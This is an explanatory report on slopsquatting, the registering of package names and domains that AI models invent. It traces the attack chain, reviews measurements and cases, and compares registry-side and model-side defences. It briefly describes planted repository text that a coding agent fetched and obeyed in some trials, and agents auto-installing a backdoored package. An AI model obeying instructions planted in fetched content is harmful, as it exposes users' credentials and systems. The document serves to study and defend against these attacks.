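# Invented names in AI output: changing the infrastructure around models or correcting the models

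## How an invented name becomes an attack, and where the chain can be cut

AI models that write code or answer questions sometimes name software packages, web domains, code repositories or AI assistant add-ons that do not exist. Researchers call these hallucinated names. "Invented name" is a plainer term for a name that referred to nothing when the model wrote it.

If nobody registers an invented name, the user gets only a failed command or a dead link. The name becomes dangerous when it is claimable, meaning that the service that issues such names would let any outsider register it. Models tend to invent the same names repeatedly, so an attacker can ask a model ordinary questions, note which names it makes up, register one and wait for other people's requests to arrive.

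Defenders can interrupt this chain by training the model or restricting its output so that it writes fewer invented names, or by changing what happens outside the model once it has written one. The choice depends on how well each approach works, how long it keeps working as models change, and who pays for it.

### Packages, registries and install commands

A package is reusable code that someone publishes under a name for other programmers to build on. A registry records who holds each name and answers requests for it. The two largest registries are PyPI, the Python Package Index, and npm, which serves JavaScript. When a programmer types an install command, such as `pip install` followed by a name, a program on their machine called the package manager fetches the package and sets it up.

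According to its documentation, pip, Python's standard package manager, adds the package name to the end of PyPI's web address and fetches the page at that address. It picks a file from that page, downloads it, reads which other packages it needs, and repeats the process for those. npm works similarly. According to its *registry* manual page, it looks up a package by name and version, by default in npm's public registry. Because the registry receives little more than the name, the lookup does not distinguish a correct name from a wrong one that someone has registered, and the registry returns whatever is published under that exact string.

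It is easy to become the owner of an invented name. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm for free, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. PyPI keeps its names in one flat list. Langa (2017) set out its policy on who may keep a name in *PEP 541*, under which all users are invited to upload at their own risk, though the maintainers declare some names unavailable in advance for security reasons. npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy forbids holding a name just to reserve it, but npm does not search its registry for squatters and warns that a name in use is not necessarily one it considers valid.

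Web domains are open in much the same way. *Phantom Squatting* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes registration under the generic endings as cheap and nearly instant. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a repository's address contains both an owner and a project name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) observes that users tend to remember only the project name, which leaves the AI system to guess the owner.

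### One request in five steps

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the firm Lasso Security, tested the chain with a harmless package. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions, and their answers repeatedly included the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. The real tool installs under a different name. Lanyado published a package under the invented one, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in the next three months. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages automatically, so the figure probably overstates how many people the models misled.

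The chain begins when a language model invents a package name. Unless it has a search tool, the model doesn't check names against a list of packages. It produces likely text, so its invented names look much like real ones. Churilov suspects that some of them arise because the name in a Python import statement can differ from the package's name on PyPI, and tutorials often mention only the import name.

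Then the application acts on the name. In a chat window, a person still decides whether to paste the command. A coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands, can install the package itself. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Security Problems for AI Agents*, argues that this removes an old safeguard, the human who notices that a name looks wrong. Reputation filters help little with domains at this point, because a domain that an attacker has just registered has no history and isn't on any blocklist.

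Whether an invented package name does harm depends on what the registry returns for it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the attack with the same request made twice. Before the attacker registers the name, the request returns "Package not found"; afterwards, it delivers malicious code. The registry also logs failed requests. Andrew Nesbitt, who created the open-source package index Ecosyste.ms, has heard these logs described as "toxic waste". Nesbitt points out that they could show defenders which missing names people keep requesting, but would be equally useful to an attacker.

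A downloaded package does no damage until its code runs. This can happen during installation, if the package carries install scripts, or later, when a program imports it. With repositories and assistant add-ons, the harmful part can be plain text that an agent reads and takes as instructions. Even then, the agent may fetch the text without carrying out the instructions. When Spira and colleagues planted such text in a repository under an invented address, the coding assistant Windsurf fetched it in all 20 trials and carried out the instructions in 13.

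Once the code runs, the damage depends on what it can reach. An agent that inherits a developer's login keys and access tokens exposes all of them. Nesbitt cites a poisoned release of a real npm package. Coding agents installed it automatically, and a hidden backdoor then sent out keys and tokens. The last two steps of that attack were the same, though it involved no invented name.

| Step | What happens | Defences that act here | Kind |
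|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model writes a name | The answer contains a name that nobody held | Training, unlearning, limits on output during generation | Model-side |
| 2. The application acts on it | A person or agent runs the command or opens the address | Name checks, approved lists, waiting periods for new packages, human approval | Environment-side |
| 3. The registry answers | "Not found", or whatever the holder put there | Blocked or reserved names, defensive registration, rules for taking names back, namespaces | Environment-side |
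| 4. The code runs | Scripts run at installation or import; an agent obeys planted text | Install scripts off, sandboxes | Environment-side |
| 5. Damage follows | The code steals keys, alters files or spreads | Narrow and short-lived credentials, no network access after the download, logs | Environment-side |

Defensive registration means registering a name only to keep an attacker from holding it. A namespace is a set of names in a registry that only one owner may use, such as all the npm names that begin with a company's handle. A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials a running program can reach. Several of the measures for agents come from *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* (Nesbitt, 2026), which presents them as ways to limit the damage when something gets through.

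Defences later in the chain depend less on how the bad package got its name. A sandbox works equally well whether the package has a misspelled name, has an invented name or is a real package that was hijacked. Retraining a model to stop inventing names helps only against invented ones.

### Environment-side, model-side and the cases in between

An environment-side defence changes what happens to the model's output, but not the output itself. A model-side defence changes what the model writes by altering its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the procedure that turns its predictions into text. A borderline case counts as model-side if the text leaving the model would differ without the defence.

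The hardest case to place is a model whose output passes through a filter built from a registry's own list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter. A model writes in tokens, fragments of a word or so, and gives every possible next token a score. PackMonitor intervenes only after it detects an install command, when it starts checking each candidate token against a list of valid package names. If adding a token would produce a fragment that begins no listed name, PackMonitor sets the token's score to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it. The model can end the name with a space or line break only once the fragment is a complete listed name. To make this fast enough for PyPI's more than 700,000 names, the system compiles the list once into a lookup structure and reuses it.

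PackMonitor counts as a model-side defence because it changes the name the model writes, even though a registry supplies the list of names. Retrieval, which puts valid package names in the prompt before the model answers, is also model-side, as is asking a model to review and rewrite its own answer. A separate program that checks the finished answer and blocks the installation of names missing from the registry is environment-side, even if it uses the same list.

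Both uses of a list can fail because an invented name joins the list once an attacker registers it. For this reason, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call it a dangerous misconception that checking names against a list can fully prevent these attacks. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on the user's own machine, makes the same objection to checks that look for a 404, the web's code for "not found". Liu and colleagues report that PackMonitor brings the rate of invented names to zero, but that rate is measured against the list, so the protection depends on the list's date and contents. Only a snapshot taken before the attacker's registration keeps the bad name out, and never refreshing the list would also shut out every honest new package. Liu and colleagues also allow for a hand-picked list of approved packages, which avoids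 the problem as long as someone keeps it up to date.

### Whose mistake the attacker exploits

In typosquatting, the oldest of these practices, an attacker registers a misspelling of a known name and waits for someone to type it by mistake. *ConfuGuard* (2025), a study of how to detect packages named this way, treats them as one case of a wider problem of confusing names that also affects web domains and container images (ready-made software environments).

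Dependency confusion exploits how a package manager chooses between registries and doesn't require a typing error. Many companies keep private packages in their own registry, and the attacker publishes a package with the same name on the public registry, usually with a higher version number. Willison (2021) noted that one pip option makes pip check both registries and install the highest version it finds. The security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in February 2021 after using it to run code inside more than 35 large companies, and he earned over $130,000 in rewards.

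In slopsquatting, an attacker registers package names that AI models invent by mistake, to target the people and agents who install them. Unit 42 calls the same practice with web domains "phantom squatting". Spira and colleagues extend the idea to repositories and add-ons, which they call "hallusquatting".

A single registration can serve more than one of these purposes. Of the 104 package names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 were one character edit away from a registered package, so a developer could also install them through a typo. Nesbitt also describes a model that learns a company's private package names from leaked code and suggests them to that company's developers, when an attacker has already registered the same names publicly. Nesbitt calls this speculative and knows of no documented case.

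Lanyado documented the attack in 2023, but the word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Nesbitt and Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, were discussing those logs of failed requests when Nesbitt remarked that the practice needed a good name. Larson suggested one ("slop" is slang for low-grade AI output), and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket on 8 April, credited Larson with coining the word and Nesbitt with spreading it. Four days later, Willison (2025) passed on the definition, which included the phrase "the AI brother of typosquatting".

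### Expected harm as a product

The five steps translate into a rough formula for the harm over a given period:

expected harm = requests × share with an invented name × share of those names that an attacker holds × share that run × damage per run

Suppose, purely for illustration, that users make 1,000,000 requests that lead to an install command, and 3% of the answers, or 30,000, contain one invented name. If attackers hold 1% of the names, 300 requests reach a malicious package. If the code runs in a fifth of those cases, there are 60 incidents, and at $5,000 each the expected harm is $300,000. Small percentages still add up when there are many requests. Spracklen and colleagues observe that a rate of a fraction of a percent, across tens of millions of code completions a day, would still yield tens of thousands of invented packages.

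Halving one factor in the formula halves the harm only if the other factors stay the same, and often they do not. If every application refuses names that are missing from the registry, the check stops 29,700 of the example's 30,000 requests with invented names. The share of requests with an invented name that gets past the check drops from 3% to 0.03%. But an attacker has registered every name that remains, so the third factor rises from 1% to 100%. The same 300 requests still reach malicious packages, because the check stopped only requests that would have failed anyway.

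The choice of names pulls the other way. Attackers have every reason to register the names that models produce most often, and Unit 42 rate an invented domain as more valuable to an attacker if a model keeps producing it at different settings and if different models agree on it. The third factor should therefore count requests, with each name weighted by how often it comes up:

share held = Σ fₖaₖ ÷ Σ fₖ

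Here fₖ is the number of times models write name k, and aₖ is 1 if an attacker holds it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 30,000 requests involve 2,000 different names, of which attackers hold 20. If those 20 are of average frequency, they receive 300 requests in total, as before. If they are instead the 20 most common names, and models write each one 300 times, they receive 6,000. The share held is then 20%, and the expected harm is $6 million. So far, Churilov's count of registrations shows no preference for the names that all five models share, though the sample was too small to detect any but a large preference.

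Defenders can also take advantage of such uneven frequencies. If a registry blocked those 20 names, attackers would have to use the others. If the remaining 1,980 names were about equally common, any 20 of them would draw about 240 requests, and the expected harm would fall from $6 million to about $240,000 without any change to a model. If the frequencies were more even, the registry would have to block many more names to get the same result.

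## How repeatable invented names are, and how often attackers claim them

Blocking the 20 most common invented names helps only if models keep writing those 20. Training an error out of a model also requires the error to repeat, because developers can correct only what they can reproduce. Attackers need names to repeat too, because they have to register a name before a model writes it again.

### Repetition in the models of 2024

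The usual baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About half of their prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For the rest, they had a language model turn descriptions of popular PyPI and npm packages into coding tasks. The commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

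These percentages depend on how the researchers collected the names. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues also showed each model the code it had written and asked which packages the code needed. Then they gave it the original task again and asked which packages the task would require. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' lists of 10 January 2024. Lanyado's earlier tests, which used different questions, found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, compared with 5.76% and 4.05% in the Spracklen study.

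An average rate doesn't show whether the same names come back, so Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already led to an invented name and ran each ten more times, using Python and four of the models. Of the original names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. Because few names fell in between, an attacker needs only a handful of repeat queries to find the names worth registering, and a defender can find them with just as few. The test repeated each prompt word for word, which limits it, because developers with the same problem will phrase it differently.

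Invented names may repeat because many of them are the model's most probable output. A model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. Spracklen and colleagues found that high temperatures produced many more invented names, but restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't help and even raised the rate slightly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that when eight models always took the most probable token, which removes chance entirely, the invented share of Python packages fell only from 24.7% to 19.3%. A model run that way gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so anyone who knows the prompt can reproduce all of those invented names.

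All 16 of the 2024 models also invented more names when the question or package had become popular within the past year. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the date a model's training data ends.

### Five models in 2026

Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one per model and prompt. In the November 2026 version of the study, Churilov withdrew the higher rates reported in earlier versions, which had relied on old package lists and counted some correct import statements as inventions. For the new version, Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries by two separate methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if neither method found it in either round, or if someone created the package only after the model wrote its name.

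| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in one column and best in the other because it returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and answers that name no packages can't contain invented ones.

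The best of these models invents names about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did two years earlier. Open models have gained on commercial ones, and the rate for DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, is now within the commercial range. The comparison across the two years is only approximate because Spracklen and colleagues got their names largely by asking the models to list packages, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look better than they are.

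Smaller open models still do much worse. The 24.7% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* is an average over eight models, some of them very small. One of these, Qwen-1.5b, invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. Counting Python's standard-library modules as inventions would have raised the average to 32.3%, which again shows how much these rates depend on what is counted.

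Churilov did not rerun the 2024 test, which repeated prompts word for word ten times, but the counts contain evidence that invented names also recur across different questions. The five models together produced 6,363 invented mentions, covering 2,282 different names. The 104 names that all five models invented are fewer than 5% of the names but account for 42% of the mentions. Each came up about 26 times on average, or roughly five times per model, while the other names averaged fewer than two mentions. Since each model saw each prompt only once, these repeats must usually have come from different questions. This partly fills the gap left by the 2024 test. It also gives a first measurement of how unevenly mentions are spread across names, which blocking depends on.

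None of these figures covers agents that search. Churilov excluded them and notes that retrieval could eliminate invented names altogether. The rate of 3.6% to 5% therefore applies to models that answer from memory. It may greatly overstate the problem for a coding agent that looks up a package before installing it, and may understate the problem for the small models that people run on their own machines.

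### How many invented names find an owner

On 29 April 2026, Churilov confidentially sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day the list went into a public repository by mistake, and it stayed accessible until 7 November. This accident let Churilov test whether publication attracts attackers. If it does, they should have registered the published names more often than comparable names that had stayed private. Churilov wrote down the plan for this comparison before checking any registry.

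Over those six months or so, someone registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1.1%. One was among the 104 published names and 24 were among the 2,178 others. The main test compared published names with unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented, matched by length and how often they came up. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

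Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the groups were small. The study could reliably detect only a large increase, from a baseline of 1% to about 10.5%, and would have missed a doubling. It is also unclear whether many attackers saw the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and one outsider copied the repository. The result offers some reassurance to researchers who worry that attackers will use their lists to choose names to claim, but it is not enough to justify publishing one.

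Of the 25 registrations, one carried malware, which npm has removed. Two were empty. The publisher of one described it as a name reservation, and the archive of the other held only a manifest. Churilov did not inspect the files of the remaining 22, so attackers held between 1 and 23 of the 2,282 names, or 0.04% to 1%. This makes the formula's estimate of expected harm uncertain by a factor of 23, even before accounting for whether attackers prefer the common names.

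The study also had no control group of plausible names that no model had invented. Honest developers like short, descriptive names too, so some of the 22 may be their new projects. The timing doesn't suggest that attackers rushed to register the names, since the earliest registration came 13 days after the list went public and the median for the unpublished names was 89 days.

Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models suggest and that had hosted malware before the tests. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with its own placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the malicious packages are gone. These names are not strictly invented, because packages once existed under them. The models may have picked them up from text that mentioned the packages, or attackers and models may have separately arrived at the same obvious names. The models still suggested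 the names after the malware was removed. If a registry deletes a malicious package and then frees its name, another attacker could claim it.

### Web addresses

The evidence on domains comes from companies that sell protection against phishing. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a 2025 test in which researchers asked GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands, using ordinary wording such as saying they had lost their bookmark. The answers contained 131 hostnames on 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive.

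Netcraft's figures count distinct domains, not answers, so they don't support its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. A model that gave the right address nine times and a wrong one once would add one right domain and one wrong domain to the count. Some of the 28 domains also had an owner already, because parked domains are registered. In Netcraft's other example, the AI search engine Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo login page that existed, which shows that a search tool can still lead users to an attacker by finding a bad address instead of inventing one.

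Unit 42 ran a much larger test with less ordinary questions. Its system wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, designed to exploit known weaknesses such as a model's readiness to accept a false premise. Two small, inexpensive models answered them at three temperatures and produced 2.1 million different URLs, about 37% of which led nowhere. That share reflects what a determined attacker can extract from a cheap model, and is a poor guide to what a typical user would see. The share was 34.64% at the lowest temperature and 43.10% at the highest, so here too most of the inventions remain when there is little randomness in the output.

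Unit 42 derive about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could claim from the dead URLs. This figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which only about 87,630 URLs had an invented root domain and the rest were invented pages or subdomains on existing domains. Those 87,630 URLs can't contain 250,000 different domains. Unit 42 may have classed some URLs as subdomains even though the parent domain was also unregistered, but they don't explain the gap.

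Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models first produced them. Within 23 days of the prediction, one had become a phishing site that imitated a postal service's online marketplace. Another offered a fake postal app for Android phones after 51 days. A single person or group registered two more within 18 minutes of each other, both for fake betting sites.

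These cases show that models can predict domains that phishers will use, but not that the phishers got the domains from a model. The partly redacted addresses combine a brand with a word such as "login", "business" or "post-app", and phishers named their sites this way long before chatbots. In the marketplace case, the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant, which Unit 42 treat as a sign that both sides reached the domain the same way. But using an assistant to build the site is not evidence that the attacker also used one to name it.

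In one of Unit 42's examples, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on 1 April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's system generated the name. One of the two models wasn't released until June 2025, so the attacker must have found the name without it. With so many domains on the list, some would also match new phishing sites by chance. Unit 42 doesn't report the total number of registrations. It also doesn't give results for a simple list of brands combined with common words, a comparison that would show how much the models add. Nor does it identify any victim who reached a phishing site through a model's answer.

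Where an attacker got the idea for a domain may not matter much to a defender, since a watch list that gives three weeks' warning of a phishing site is useful even if the phisher never asked a model anything. But it matters a great deal when choosing between the two kinds of defence, because correcting the models would not have stopped an attacker who thought of the domain without a model's help and sent out the link by email.

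### Package cases

To prove a case of slopsquatting, an investigator would have to show that a model wrote the name before the attacker registered it, and that the attacker chose it for that reason. To prove harm, the investigator would also have to find a victim who installed the package because a model had named it. In the two best-documented cases, the claimed names did receive requests, but the person who claimed each name was a researcher.

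The first is Lanyado's `huggingface-cli`. Durnas adds in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the instructions of one of its public repositories. Anyone who followed those instructions would have made the same request, even without using a model.

The second case spread almost entirely by copying. On 14 January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered `react-codeshift` on npm. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. No such package had ever existed, but Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. Durnas traces the name to a single upload of 47 skill files (written instructions for coding agents) and presumes that a language model had generated them and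 nobody had tested the result. Other people then copied the files and translated them into Japanese. After Eriksen claimed the name, the package kept getting a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

An invented name can recur because a model keeps producing it, or because someone saved it once in a file that agents keep reading. A better model would still find the name in the file. People also make this mistake without AI. Eriksen recounts in *npx Confusion* that a database tool's official documentation included an instruction to run a package that did not exist.

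The link to models is weaker for malicious packages. In October 2025, Koi Security described a campaign of 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, which it named PhantomRaven, and stated that the attacker had chosen names that AI models invent. One was `unused-imports`, where the real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi reasoned that such names are close enough to real ones that an AI "might suggest them", but reported no test in which a model did. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) found 88 more packages by the same attacker and also call them slopsquatting. However, they think the attacker chose many of the names expecting developers to leave off the first part of a package's name, which is a human error.

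The author's purpose is also in doubt. The packages collected email addresses and details of the victim's build systems, but the author told Endor Labs, Misal and Raj's company, that this was security research without malicious intent. Endor Labs then softened the wording of its report. Durnas, at Aikido, acknowledges that the names in such cases fit the pattern but that the company cannot prove what the attackers meant by them.

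The largest campaign labelled as slopsquatting also has the weakest evidence for that label. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reported in August 2026 that someone had published more than 700 packages within 48 hours, all of which installed software for stealing data and controlling the victim's computer. Despite the title, the text says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) quoted the same phrase from Paul McCarty, a researcher at OpenSourceMalware.

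Nobody appears to have tested whether a model would produce any of these names. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gives a simpler explanation, that the attacker automated the work and combined recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (for "buy now, pay later") with other words. Sonatype do not mention invented names. The campaign also has links to Russian payment firms, so the attacker may have been imitating those firms' internal packages, which would make it dependency confusion, but neither company has shown this. Until someone finds the names in the output of a model that predates the packages, the campaign is evidence of mass registration on npm, not of slopsquatting.

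The closest thing to a confirmed attack is the single malicious registration in Churilov's data. A model wrote the name in April 2026, and someone later published malware under it. It is unknown whether the attacker knew that models invent this name, or whether any model led a victim to it. Evidence of this would be hard to find even if attacks were common, because install requests don't show the registry who or what suggested the name. It is well established that attackers have the opportunity and that requests arrive once someone claims an invented name. A deliberate attack has likely reached a victim this way, but none has been documented.

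## Correcting the model

If models stopped inventing names, attackers would have nothing to register, and registries and users could go on as before. Spracklen's team favours this solution. According to eeNews Europe's *LLMs used to code can introduce serious errors*, the researchers accept that checking names against a master list may help, but contend that the best remedy is to work on the models themselves during development. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

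1. The correction also works on prompts that the developers did not use in training.
2. The model loses little of its other ability.
3. The list that separates real names from invented ones is correct.
4. Every provider adopts the correction.

Tests on small models partly support the first two. The third fails when an attacker has already registered the name, and the fourth is far from true.

### Why models invent names

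Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, and prove that a model that fails at judging must also fail at writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

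The misjudgement rate is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify a statement in a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements, and δ is the model's calibration error, which is usually small after pretraining. When false statements far outnumber valid ones, the last two terms are close to zero. Arbitrary facts are the worst case because they have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

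Package names are partly arbitrary in the same way. Programmers import Google's Protocol Buffers library as `google.protobuf` but install it as `protobuf`, and no rule connects the two. Liu and colleagues, who built PackMonitor, note that a model may suggest `google-protobuf` instead.

Kalai and colleagues did not study packages. Their argument explains why a model gets names wrong, but not why it repeats the same wrong name. In their example, a model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different dates. Package names follow conventions, which probably makes one wrong guess much more likely than the others.

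Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score and never lowers it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The nine include SWE-bench, in which a model's changes to a program must pass the project's tests. A change that imports an invented package fails and scores the same as no change at all.

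Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain this much by answering:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure of a package name would lose one point on average by writing it. Most corrections that researchers have tried on package names don't teach the model to hold back when it is unsure. They supply real names or make invented ones less likely, but the model still has to answer.

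### Help while the model is answering

Spracklen and colleagues tested retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning on two open models. Retrieval, which adds valid package names to the prompt, lowered DeepSeek-Coder's share of invented packages from 16.14% to 12.24%, according to figures Liu and colleagues quote from that work.

Self-checking, in which a model reviews and rewrites its own answer, barely helped CodeLlama, whose rate of invented names fell from 26.28% to 25.51%. Yet the team's *USENIX Package Hallucination Poster* reports that three of four models recognised their own inventions more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama may have been the exception, or it may have replaced the names it discarded with others that were no better.

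The effect of retrieval also depends heavily on the programming language. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested retrieval on eight small models by adding five packages from the registry to each prompt. The average share of invented package names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. For Python, Ruby and Rust, retrieval lowered the rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language. For JavaScript, it raised the rate in seven of the eight models, and the average rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that their npm index or its settings caused the increase, so a better search might remove the problem. Self-checking lowered the overall average to 25.6%, the same as always choosing the most probable token.

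Even with good retrieval, some searches will find nothing suitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that training on ordinary tests still rewards a model for guessing when a search fails.

PackMonitor restricts a model to listed package names after an install command. Liu and colleagues tested it on five models, using coding tasks that another model wrote to provoke invented names. The models invented 3.25% to 8.39% of packages without the filter and none with it, but answers took 7% to 28% longer with the filter. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, did not change, but those problems ask for short functions, so the filter never activates.

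Liu and colleagues tested the filter only on `pip install` commands in chat answers. It does not apply to import statements, and they have not extended it to requirements files, which list a project's packages, or to configuration files for automated builds. A coding agent can install packages from any of these.

A listed name can also be wrong for the task. The filter never goes back to an earlier token, so if a model starts to write `google-protobuf` and that name isn't listed, it must finish with a real name that begins the same way, even if that package is unrelated to the task. Liu and colleagues counted how many packages the models recommended with the filter on, but did not test whether they suited the task. Most such mistakes would be harmless, but they would be harder to notice than a "not found" message.

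### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, in this case answers without invented names. It lowered the rate of such names much further than retrieval or self-checking did, to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder and 10.27% for CodeLlama.

Model editing aims to do the same with a much smaller change. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BOUND. It starts with 50 prompts that often make a model invent names. For each one, BOUND calculates how strongly the model prefers the opening tokens of invented names to those of valid ones, and finds the five weight matrices that affect this preference most. It then trains small additions to those matrices, leaving the original weights unchanged.

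The training aims to make the valid names more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping the model's predictions on other prompts close to the original. An edit takes under two minutes on a research server. The result occupies 731 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy.

### Adaptive Unlearning, step by step

Unlearning is training that makes a model less likely to produce particular outputs. It normally starts from a fixed list of things to forget, but nobody can list in advance every name that a model will invent. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, therefore have the model produce its own list. Their method, Adaptive Unlearning, repeats these steps:

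1. **Sampling.** The current model writes code for a set of 20 prompts and then names the packages that the code requires.
2. **Registry labels.** A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list. It labels the names it finds as valid and the rest as invented.
3. **Three classes of token.** The program sorts the tokens into valid names, invented names and everything else, including code and punctuation.
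4. **Training.** The model trains on the same labelled answers several times before it writes new ones.
5. **Rewording.** When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewrites the original prompt in other words that still call for the same packages. It does this up to six times per prompt.

Each class of token has its own loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce:

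total loss = 1.00 × L(valid) + 1.25 × L(invented) + 1.00 × L(other)

For valid names and other tokens, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token it wrote. Reducing this loss makes valid names more likely and keeps the surrounding code from changing. An early version ignored the other tokens, and the model's coding became much worse. Some answers ran on indefinitely.

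The loss for an invented name simplifies to:

L(invented) = log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting that controls the strength of the suppression. At the start r is 1 and the loss is log 2. As the name becomes rare, r and the loss approach zero, and the updates to the model shrink toward zero too. Gradient ascent, an older method, increases the model's error on unwanted text. Its updates don't shrink in this way, so it can ruin the model if taken too far.

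Repeated training on the same answers was essential. The share of invented names stayed at 13.8% when the model made one pass over the answers before new sampling, but fell to 4.0% with 14 passes. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues also follow one prompt, about a web framework for the Python standards WSGI and ASGI. The model first recommended packages named `wsgi` and `asgi`, which did not exist. During training it switched to `uvicorn`, a real web server, and `wsgiref`, which comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed. The labels favor any name on PyPI, whether or not the package suits the task.

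The team tested two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The coding scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Method | Invented share, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented share, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.23% | 67.0 | 27.75% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 67.0 | 13.75% | 77.4 |
| Suppression loss alone, without the new method's other parts | 14.17% | 66.1 | 17.58% | 76.2 |
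| Training on selected outputs of the model itself | 11.84% | 51.7 | 16.66% | 67.8 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.6 | 6.13% | 73.2 |

Adaptive Unlearning is clearly the best of these methods on the smaller model. The choice is harder on the larger model, because gradient ascent halves the share of invented names with almost no loss in coding performance, while Adaptive Unlearning cuts that share by 78% but lowers coding performance by 4.2 points.

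### Whether the correction reaches new prompts

The 21.23% and 27.75% are far above the rates of current commercial models because the team chose prompts that provoke inventions. They made 40 test prompts by having ChatGPT reword each of the 20 training prompts twice. Because the tasks stayed the same, the results show that the correction still works when a prompt is reworded, but not that it carries over to a different programming problem.

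The test may also make the method look slightly better than it is. The team reports a rate of 3.9% on held-out prompts with six rewordings per prompt and 6.3% with ten, and it used six in the main experiment. If the team used the same 40 prompts to choose the settings and measure the result, the measured rate will be somewhat too low.

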